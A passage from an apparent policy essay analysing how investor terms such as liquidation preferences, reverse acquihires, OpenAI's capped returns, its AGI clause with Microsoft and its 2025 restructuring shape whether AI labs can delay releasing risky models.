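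A holder of about 5% of the common stock sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going. Laster found that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent, so he applied Delaware's strictest test, which requires directors to prove that a deal was entirely fair. The process was unfair because the directors had not considered the common stockholders' interests, set up an independent committee or obtained an outside opinion on whether the deal was fair.

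The directors still won because the price was fair. The common stock was worth nothing before the sale, so it was fair for its holders to receive nothing. The defendants' expert valued the company at $51.9 million if it carried out its business plan, which was less than both the sale price and the preference. Trados could have created value for common stockholders only by outgrowing a preference that was rising by 8% a year, and Laster saw no realistic chance of that.

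Under Laster's reasoning, a lab's directors have some legal room to wait. They must honor preferred investors' contracts, but where they have discretion they should generally favor the common stock. Investors who wanted their liquidation preference paid quickly have no claim merely because the board chose to wait. But the legal test concerns what stockholders receive, so it would not stop a board from selling a cautious lab to a reckless buyer at a fair price.

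The case also shows how investors can pressure a company without a formal right to force a sale. When the new chief executive asked the venture firms for more money, each refused, and Laster found that no outside venture firm would invest if the existing ones would not. A small lab that stopped selling new models for a year could easily be in the same position.

A similar dispute arose over Zoox, a self-driving car company that Amazon bought for $1.3 billion. The first $1.07 billion was due to lenders and preferred stockholders, and common stockholders received little, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

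### How investors persuade founders to sell

Trados's payments to managers were fairly typical. Broughman and Fried studied 50 venture-backed Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004, at an average price of $55 million. Investors in 42 of them kept their preferred stock instead of converting it, so the conflict over preferences was common.

Founders and executives can resist a sale by voting against it, threatening to sue or refusing to work for the buyer. Investors often paid to overcome this resistance. In 16 of the sales they gave executives bonuses averaging $1.63 million, and in 11 they gave common stockholders an average of $3.7 million more than their contracts required. Investors made at least one of these payments in 45% of sales, and in those sales the payments averaged 9% of the price. Investors sometimes threatened to blacklist founders or diluted common stockholders' votes,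 but open coercion was rare.

The sample is small and old, and it includes only companies that were sold, so it cannot show how often founders blocked a sale. It does suggest that investors need the founders' cooperation and can often buy it cheaply. The price would be much higher at an AI lab, where a buyer mainly wants the researchers, who can get jobs elsewhere.

### Why preferences matter little at the largest labs

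Anthropic had raised roughly $141 billion before filing to list. Even if all of it had carried a one-times preference, the preferences would have totaled only about 13% of the company's value the day after it listed. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025). Microsoft's 27% stake is worth many times that, so a right to get the $13 billion back first would add very little.

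The latest investors in a lab have the most reason to care about a liquidation preference because they paid the highest price. Someone who bought shares at a $900 billion valuation with a one-times preference would get more by using it than by converting to common stock in any sale below $900 billion. But the preference would matter only if the lab had a buyer with hundreds of billions of dollars, regulators who would allow the deal and a board that wanted to sell. Anthropic's liquidation preferences ended when its preferred stock converted to common stock at the listing.

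### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Preferences could matter much more at labs that have raised a lot of money and are falling behind. Three such labs made deals in 2024 in which a large technology company hired their founders and key staff and paid to license their technology. Broughman and colleagues call this a reverse acquihire and describe the license fee as a cloaked payoff to the start-up's investors. Such a deal resembles a purchase but avoids the usual merger review, which had become a serious obstacle. US antitrust enforcers challenged three acquisitions of start-ups from 2012 to 2019 and 14 from 2020 to 2023.

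Hutchinson (2026) explains in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that a buyer that mainly wants the people still pays for a license because the fee gives investors something in return for not suing the founders and directors who let the staff leave.

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. Nine months later, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, including two of its founders, according to Hu and Varghese in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. Microsoft paid $620 million for a license and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reported that investors were to get $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in.

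Hutchinson cites figures of $1.50 per dollar invested in the $225 million first round and $1.10 per dollar invested in the $1.3 billion second round. Together those payments would come to almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft's fee. Inflection also used unspent cash and sought a partial refund from its cloud provider, according to the South China Morning Post. Some of the second round was cloud credit, so Inflection may not have had to repay all of it in cash.

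Amazon made its deal with Adept in June 2024. Adept's investors roughly recovered the $414 million they had put in, while the company received about $25 million and kept about a third of its staff, according to Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*.

Character.AI's investors did much better. The company had raised $193 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI*. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that in August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal that paid investors $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. The deal valued the company at $2.5 billion, though it had earlier discussed a $5 billion valuation with investors, according to PYMNTS.

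| Lab | Invested before the deal | Investors received | What happened to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | $1.10 or $1.50 per dollar | Lost most of its staff; turned to business customers |
| Adept | $414 million | About $1 per dollar | Kept about a third of its staff |
| Character.AI | $193 million | About 2.5 times the last round's share price | Kept its chatbots; stopped building its own models |

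Adept's investors got about what a one-times preference would have paid them in a sale, and Inflection's later investors got slightly more. Character.AI's price was so far above the money it had raised that a one-times preference would hardly have mattered.

There is little sign that investors forced any of these deals to meet a fund's deadline. Inflection's second-round investors had held their shares for less than a year and had hoped for a far larger gain. The quick payout still helped their internal rate of return, since a 10% gain over nine months is about 14% a year. Hutchinson notes that a fund can reinvest money it gets back early enough.

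The conflict at Inflection was in some ways the reverse of the one at Trados. Broughman and Fried had pointed out that founders may want a deal that pays them well but gives investors only a modest return, and Inflection's deal with Microsoft fits that description. Microsoft's total cost, including staff pay, probably exceeded $1 billion, according to Fast Company Middle East. That would mean more than $350 million for the people it hired.

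These deals left the labs' safety promises with companies that no longer had the same researchers. In July 2023 Inflection, Microsoft, Google and four other companies had promised the White House that they would test AI systems before release, which is weaker than a delay commitment. If Inflection had also promised to withhold a dangerous model, neither a license nor a job offer would have bound Microsoft to do the same. The staff would have continued their work under Microsoft's policies.

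Character.AI lost its founders and about 30 of its researchers but kept responsibility for a product used by teenagers. In January 2026, the company and Google settled lawsuits from families who said Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' deaths and other harm (Fortune, 2026). The suits do not show that the deal made the chatbots less safe. *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau) reported that a year after the deal, the company was discussing a sale, or new funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

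### Later deals and new terms

Large technology companies made more of these deals in 2025. Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive. Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, a coding-tool maker, left about 250 employees behind, according to Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025). Walker (2025) explains in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* that Windsurf paid out Google's license fee to shareholders as a dividend. Hutchinson also lists the chipmaker Nvidia's deal for Enfabrica. These deals show that investors can now get paid without a formal sale, but they provide little evidence about delay commitments because none of the start-ups was a leading developer of general-purpose models.

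Some investors have responded by changing their contracts. EquityZen, a marketplace for private shares, describes company charters that treat a technology license combined with a mass transfer of staff as a liquidation, which would trigger the preference. Other charters give preferred stockholders a separate vote if executives would receive more than a certain share of the proceeds. EquityZen gives no figures on how common these clauses are. At a lab, the clauses could make it harder for a rival to hire away a cautious team, though investors could also consent in return for a larger payment.

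The most sought-after AI start-ups, by contrast, have given investors fewer rights. According to the law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In*, their founders increasingly get control of the board, ten votes per share and vetoes over sales and new funding. Investors may be able to block a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. If that multiple were three, the investor in the earlier example, who put in $1 billion for 25%, could block only sales below $12 billion. Some contracts also set times when founders can sell part of their stock. Goodwin stresses that these terms appear in only a small part of the market and that standard investor protections remain the norm elsewhere.

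A founder with a veto over sales could have stopped the Trados deal, and could stop investors from selling a lab that had paused for safety work. But the same founder could also ignore investors who wanted more caution, so founder control protects a delay only while the founder wants one. Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture investors have been giving up their traditional role of monitoring companies and handing founders more control, while start-ups take greater risks.

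## How OpenAI's capped returns affected investors' patience

A capped return limits the total an investor can receive to a multiple of the sum invested, so it matters only when a company does very well. OpenAI raised money this way from 2019 until it removed the caps in 2025. Its investors had agreed to give up the largest gains, so one might expect them to have tolerated a slow release better than ordinary shareholders would.

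### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees became limited partners. The nonprofit became the general partner, the position a venture firm holds in its own fund, and the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. As OpenAI (2019) explained, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

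Other terms protected decisions that might cost investors money. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. OpenAI was also willing to avoid a race by merging with another developer that shared its values, even if its investors then received nothing. It hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

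OpenAI later warned investors on its website that they could lose all their money, heise online's *Investments are donations* reported. It said they would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. OpenAI could also reinvest all its cash instead of paying any out. A venture fund with a ten-year term that bought a stake in OpenAI therefore had no date on which it could demand its money.

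### How high the caps were

Most of what is known about the individual caps comes from co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that gives the terms of Microsoft's three investments. The Next Web reported the University of Michigan's stake from the trial documents.

| Investor | Invested | Cap | Most it could receive |
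|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | 100x | $2 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6x at first | $60 billion at first |

The jury found in 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to The National Law Review, so his lawyers' account of the partnership remains one side's version. The figures for the caps look reliable, because Microsoft's three caps add up to $92 billion, the return that its president, Brad Smith, projected in a January 2023 memo to the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the memo's figures in court but added that the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported.

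In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote of the original cap, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." She noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies.

Journalists reported in 2023 that the caps would grow by 20% a year from 2025. Trial evidence supports this for Microsoft, including a footnote in Smith's memo that described the increase. The evidence is less clear on how much of Microsoft's investment the increase covered. Musk's lawyers applied it only to the $10 billion investment, which would have raised Microsoft's total cap from $92 billion to about $156 billion after four increases. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) applies it to the whole $92 billion and adds inflation, which would have raised the cap to at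 least $191 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, spoke of 20% increases for investors in general, so other investors probably had the same term.

In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the blogger Irpan (2020) asked how anyone could know that the 100x cap would not later become 1000x. If the cap grew 20% a year, it would reach 1000x in about 13 years.

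### What a cap does to an investor's choices

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1% of a lab, with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The investor receives 1% of the lab's value or $1 billion, whichever is smaller, reaching the cap when the lab is worth $100 billion. (OpenAI's actual rules for sharing profits were more complicated.) Now suppose the lab can make a reckless bet, such as releasing a model it has barely tested, with even odds of tripling its value or losing all of it. The table compares what the 1% stake would be worth with and without a cap.

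| Lab's value before the bet | Ordinary stake: no bet | Ordinary stake: average from bet | Capped stake: no bet | Capped stake: average from bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $150 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| $90 billion | $900 million | $1.35 billion | $900 million | $500 million |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $4.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

When the lab is worth $10 billion, the cap is too far away to matter, and the capped investor favors the bet as an ordinary shareholder would. At $90 billion, the investor can gain only another $100 million from success but could lose $900 million, so the bet is a bad one. With these odds, the investor turns against it once the lab is worth more than $50 billion. The best argument for a cap as a safety measure is that investors close to it have little to gain from recklessness and a lot to lose.

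When the lab is worth $300 billion, the investor can collect the full $1 billion and gains nothing from further growth. The lab could lose two-thirds of its value and the investor would still receive the full amount. But the investor does care when the money arrives. At a discount rate of 20%, $1 billion paid a year from now is worth $833 million today, so each year of delay removes a sixth of the value. A five-year delay reduces it to $402 million.

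This can make a capped investor less patient than an ordinary one. In the earlier example, a year of safety work cut the chance of a ruinous accident from 10% to 2%. With a fixed $1 billion cap, the investor expects $900 million from a release now. Waiting a year raises the expected return to $980 million, but that is worth only $817 million today, so the investor opposes the delay. Enough growth during the extra year could persuade an ordinary shareholder to accept the delay, but not an investor who is already at the cap.

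A cap that grows by 20% a year removes this penalty for an investor who discounts at 20%. After a year the cap is $1.2 billion, which is worth $1 billion today. The safer release is therefore worth $980 million, compared with $900 million for releasing now, so the investor prefers to wait. An investor who discounts at 10% would gain about 9% for each year the payment was delayed, while one who discounts at 30% would still lose about 8%.

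However, the growing cap would restrain investors less if the lab's value grew more slowly than the cap. After ten years the cap would be $6.2 billion, and a 1% holder would reach it only if the lab were worth $619 billion. An investor well short of the cap would be closer to the position of an ordinary shareholder, with plenty to gain from a bet. A cap can make investors less greedy, but making them patient requires some reward for waiting, and that reward weakens the cap.

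OpenAI's nonprofit would have paid for the 20% annual increases in investors' caps. Schizer testified that under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone's capped amounts, and only about $6 billion of this was for the nonprofit. The nonprofit would get the rest of its money only after investors had received theirs, so each increase put more claims ahead of it. Musk's lawyers put outside investors' total claims at $261 billion. If all of these grew at 20%, the first year would add about $52 billion. The nonprofit, which controlled the company, would have had a financial reason from 2025 to pay investors off quickly, although its duty was to the mission.

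These payments were a long way off, as OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. At a 20% discount rate, a fixed $92 billion paid to Microsoft in 2033 would have been worth about $15 billion in 2023, only slightly more than the $13 billion it had invested. That may explain why the 2023 deal included an increase in the cap.

### Microsoft's other reasons to hurry

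The cap limited what Microsoft could earn as an investor, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's cloud provider. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from any capped return. New OpenAI products would bring Azure more business, and the cap did not apply to Azure's revenue.

By 2019 Microsoft had supplied 85% of the partnership's capital, which gave it an effective veto over mergers, payouts and changes to the company's structure, but not over when OpenAI released a model. The prospect of further investment probably gave Microsoft more influence than the veto did. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. Musk's lawyers also claimed that Microsoft had cut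 its first investment from $2 billion to $1 billion to "press OpenAI to commercialize".

In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella replied, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best." Together with the revenue target, this is good evidence that a capped investor can still press a lab to sell more, sooner. It is much weaker evidence that Microsoft cut short any safety work, because charging for an existing chatbot is very different from releasing a model that OpenAI believed to be dangerous, and because Musk's side chose which documents to file.

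Microsoft was also entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* (Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo). A revenue share pays out even while the lab is losing money, so Microsoft did not have to wait for a profit or an exit. But delays would cost Microsoft money right away. If OpenAI held back a product that would have brought in $10 billion in a year, Microsoft would receive $2 billion less that year.

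### The clause on artificial general intelligence

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's board could in principle have declared a system AGI without releasing it, and refused to let Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sell it. The AGI clause could therefore have protected a decision to withhold OpenAI's most powerful model if the board declared it AGI, but not a decision to withhold a dangerous model that fell short of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license pre-AGI technology if doing so went against its mission. By 2021, according to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft had the right to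 commercialize any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI.

OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft made the AGI clause much harder to use. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes reporting by The Information that OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. To free itself from Microsoft, OpenAI now had to show not only that a system was very capable but also that it could make enough money to pay those investors in full, which would be hard to do with a model it was keeping off the market.

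In October 2025 the companies changed the terms again. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This removed most of the original clause's protection for a withheld model. OpenAI (2025) also announced that the revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had $50 billion in annual revenue and the share were 20%, it would save $10 billion if the panel verified AGI a year sooner.

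OpenAI therefore gained from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft gained from a late declaration, and neither had a financial reason to delay a release. Microsoft would have done best if OpenAI sold as much as possible before declaring AGI. The 2025 terms also gave OpenAI a reason to quickly train a system that would convince the panel, so any pressure the clause put on safety probably affected decisions about training. There is no sign that it did so in the six months those terms lasted.

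In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying their revenue share to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. The rate is still 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the limit is $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue. If OpenAI earns that much by the end of 2030 despite delaying a product, the delay only makes Microsoft wait for its money. Otherwise, Microsoft loses its share of any sales pushed past 2030. The new terms removed the reward for declaring AGI early but left Microsoft with a deadline similar to a venture fund's.

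### Whether the caps drove investors away

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the law professor Weiss (2026) treats OpenAI's caps as one part of a structure that also included the nonprofit's control and managers' duty to put safety above profit. The main argument for the caps is that if OpenAI succeeded enormously, most of the money would not have gone to investors. The capped terms would have paid the nonprofit more than an ordinary 26% share, the size of its stake after the 2025 restructuring, once OpenAI had distributed about $363 billion in total. That threshold assumes no 20% increases in investors' claims. After four such increases to all the claims, it would have been roughly $750 billion. These figures leave out investors who came in after the 2023 deal, but OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, so the caps could have been worth a great deal to the nonprofit.

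The argument against the caps is that OpenAI could not raise enough money with them. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 OpenAI's unusual structure was making it harder to raise more from investors. Altman argued in May 2025 that capped profits had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Competition is a weak reason for investors to object to a cap, though, because it makes huge profits less likely, and a cap matters only to investors who think they might reach it.

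The caps did not keep every large investor away. Microsoft invested $13 billion under them, though it also got a growing cap and a share of revenue. Later investors may have disliked the nonprofit's control more than the limit on their returns. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. Because investors had to accept the caps and the nonprofit's control together, it is hard to say how much money the caps alone cost OpenAI.

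## The financing deadlines behind OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's capped-profit terms gave investors no date on which they could demand money, but the investors who joined in October 2024 could ask for their cash back unless OpenAI removed the caps and ended the nonprofit's control within two years. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, added a second deadline, nine months before the first. Both deadlines applied to OpenAI's legal structure, so they could affect a decision to delay a model only indirectly, by changing who controlled the company and whose interests its directors had to consider.

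### Why investors wanted to end nonprofit control

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, without consulting Microsoft, its largest investor. Within about a day Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman returned four days after the firing, with a new board. Text messages that GeekWire found among the exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit show Microsoft executives screening candidates for that board, although Microsoft had no seat on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied "No" when Altman asked about one person.

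Investors had learned that a few directors could dismiss the chief executive without consulting them. In a May 2025 letter obtained by Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its unusual governance. OpenAI was seeking approval to restructure, so it had reason to stress the problem. Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but both accounts can be true, since some investors may have refused while others wanted to invest more than OpenAI would accept.

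### The October 2024 deadline

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in that round at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors received convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares when certain conditions are met. Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024) reports that the notes would convert only if OpenAI became a for-profit that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled, and removed the cap on returns. If it did not do so within two years, investors could take back their money or renegotiate the valuation. The Peak's *OpenAI closes record funding round*, citing documents seen by The New York Times, reports that the money would instead turn into debt in that case.

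Repaying the $6.6 billion would have hurt OpenAI, which was losing more than $5 billion a year on revenue of $3.6 billion. But the right to reclaim money is worth most when a company is in trouble, and by March 2025 SoftBank was willing to invest at a valuation of $260 billion, about 66% higher than the one at which these investors had bought in. An investor who took a refund would have given up a large gain, so most would probably have asked for better terms instead.

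Thrive Capital, a venture firm that committed about $1.2 billion, also negotiated an option to invest another $1 billion the following year at the same valuation if OpenAI met a revenue goal. At SoftBank's price, those shares would have been worth roughly $1.7 billion. The option gave Thrive a reason to want fast sales growth, though OpenAI would have gained little from selling shares so cheaply.

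The investors seem to have wanted a deadline because they were paying for ordinary shares that did not yet exist. The two-year limit probably did not come from any fund's end date. A typical ten-year fund still making new investments in 2024 would have run well past 2026, and Microsoft and Nvidia, which also invested, have no fund term.

### SoftBank's earlier deadline

On March 31, 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI in two payments, including money from co-investors. The first payment, $10 billion, was due in April. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company's owners receive its profits, so OpenAI had to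 replace its system of capped claims on profits. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank's commitment for the second payment would fall to $10 billion.

Accounts of the penalty differ because SoftBank planned to have co-investors supply up to $10 billion of its investment. NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* put the possible cut at $10 billion for the whole round. That matches SoftBank's terms if the co-investors still supplied their $10 billion. If they had pulled out, OpenAI would have received $20 billion instead of $40 billion. The deadline therefore put between $10 billion and $20 billion of the $40 billion at risk.

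The 2024 investors had reportedly demanded an end to both the profit caps and nonprofit control. SoftBank's published condition did not mention nonprofit control, so OpenAI could satisfy SoftBank by removing the caps alone, which made a compromise with regulators much easier.

SoftBank also had reasons to want the restructuring done quickly. It planned to borrow most of the money for the April payment from Mizuho and other banks, so it would be paying interest while it waited for shares. Once OpenAI had restructured, SoftBank would get preferred stock that carried a one-times liquidation preference and would convert to common stock if OpenAI went public.

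### How OpenAI's first plan failed

OpenAI (2024) announced its first plan on December 27, about twelve weeks after the funding round. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would be well funded, hold a stake in the corporation and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer oversee the business.

Former staff objected immediately. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AI policy work, warned that a rich nonprofit working on other causes would leave the company free to become a "normal company". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he argued that product decisions, including safety measures, also had to serve the original mission. A large charitable budget would not help if the company released a dangerous model.

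The attorneys general of Delaware and California could act on such objections because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and each state's attorney general can sue to protect a charity's purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, a week after the funding round.

Musk, who had donated to OpenAI in its early years, asked a federal court to block the restructuring. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, because it was unclear whether the donations had created a charitable trust that gave Musk a right to sue. She wrote that if they had, the balance would favor preserving OpenAI's structure until a trial. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that she repeatedly noted that the attorneys general clearly had a right to sue. The law professor Michael Dorff told the newsletter that a nonprofit can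 normally change its purpose only when the old one is defunct, and that OpenAI's purpose of developing AI safely was not defunct.

That ruling came four weeks before the SoftBank agreement, so OpenAI accepted the December 2025 deadline knowing that two state officials could delay the restructuring in court.

In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published in April, former employees and others urged the attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's control. They asked why safeguards that Altman described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups also opposed the plan.

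OpenAI reversed course on May 5, 2025, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though the company still planned to remove its caps on investor returns. In a letter to employees that Fortune (2025) quoted, Altman credited the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

Investors accepted the compromise calmly. SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed", and Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The caps seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the nonprofit's formal control, at least for SoftBank. The 2024 investors may have been willing to give up one of their two conditions, or may have expected the remaining control to be weak.

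Critics doubted OpenAI's new plan. Page Hedley, a former employee, said it did "not seem at all like a victory", according to Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?*. The old operating agreement had put the mission ahead of profit, but directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two. The nonprofit's power to replace those directors would not change their legal duties while they served.

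### Microsoft's price for its consent

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval, because Microsoft had held a veto over changes to the structure since 2019. The companies signed a preliminary agreement on September 11, 2025, and gave themselves 45 days to settle the terms.

Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated OpenAI's value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. Microsoft had a reason to prefer the lower figure because its capped claim was a sum of money, and a given sum is a larger share of a less valuable company. For example, a $50 billion claim would be 28% of OpenAI at a value of $177 billion but only 14% at $353 billion.

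The preliminary agreement gave Microsoft a 32.5% stake in OpenAI, which fell to about 27% after SoftBank's investment. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud computing business, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. SoftBank's deadline was less than four months away, so a refusal from Microsoft or a long dispute could have cost OpenAI at least $10 billion. That strengthened Microsoft's position, but there is no sign that Microsoft threatened to let the deadline pass. GeekWire reported that Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified at the trial that the company had never rejected a request for approval.

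### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the deal on October 10 and 13 and signed an agreement with the state on October 27. On October 28, Delaware announced that it would not object, and the restructuring closed, 64 days before the end of the year.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares, which *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) links to a valuation milestone, so the Foundation gains more if the company becomes much more valuable. In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to all returns above investors' caps.

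SoftBank paid the rest of its own commitment on December 26, five days before the deadline, and then owned about 11% of OpenAI, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026, it agreed to invest another $30 billion. That deal was subject only to customary closing conditions, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), so OpenAI no longer had to change its structure to get the money.

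The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint and remove directors. (Anthropic uses the same name for stock that has almost no votes.) The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its stated mission or issue other shares that can vote for directors.

But the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires it to give the state at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general has no automatic veto and would have to use those 21 days to negotiate or go to court.

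### What the safety terms require

The most unusual term, in the company's certificate of incorporation, requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider anything else, including "the pecuniary interests of stockholders."

Suppose a model could earn $10 billion next year, but testers find that it might help someone attack a power grid. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost revenue when deciding whether to delay the release, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. If an investor sued them over the delay, they could reply that the company's charter barred them from considering the investor's loss.

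The rule has two important gaps. First, the memorandum does not fully define "safety and security issue", though the term includes all decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee. Executives could describe a release date as a commercial matter, and directors would then go back to balancing interests. Second, the mission includes making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and OpenAI has long argued that it needs vast sums to do that. A director could conclude that meeting an investor's deadline serves the mission, and therefore consider the money.

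The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. It reviews safety practices in the development and deployment of models and can require measures to reduce a risk. It can even halt a release that the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

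The memorandum mentions halting the release of models and AI systems, but not halting training. The committee's role in overseeing development might allow it to order a training run stopped, but the wording is less explicit. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but is not allowed to sit on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors, plus any additional safety information they get. Within a year of the deal, at least one other nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The remaining directors could serve on both boards, so the people who oversee the company for the nonprofit could largely be the same people who run it. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties in each role.

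The committee already had most of its power. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the right of approval as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general made that power harder to remove. OpenAI must now tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and Delaware about significant changes in governance.

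### Who can enforce the terms

Only California and the OpenAI nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, and neither can end it without the other's consent. A superior court in San Francisco would settle any dispute between them. Delaware's attorney general can also act, because under that state's law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

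Ordinary people have far less power. OpenAI (2026) argued in a court filing that California law lets only a director, a certain number of members or the attorney general seek the removal of a nonprofit's director. Musk, a former donor and director, was none of these, and the court had already ruled that he could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. An outside researcher who believed OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model would therefore have to persuade an attorney general to intervene.

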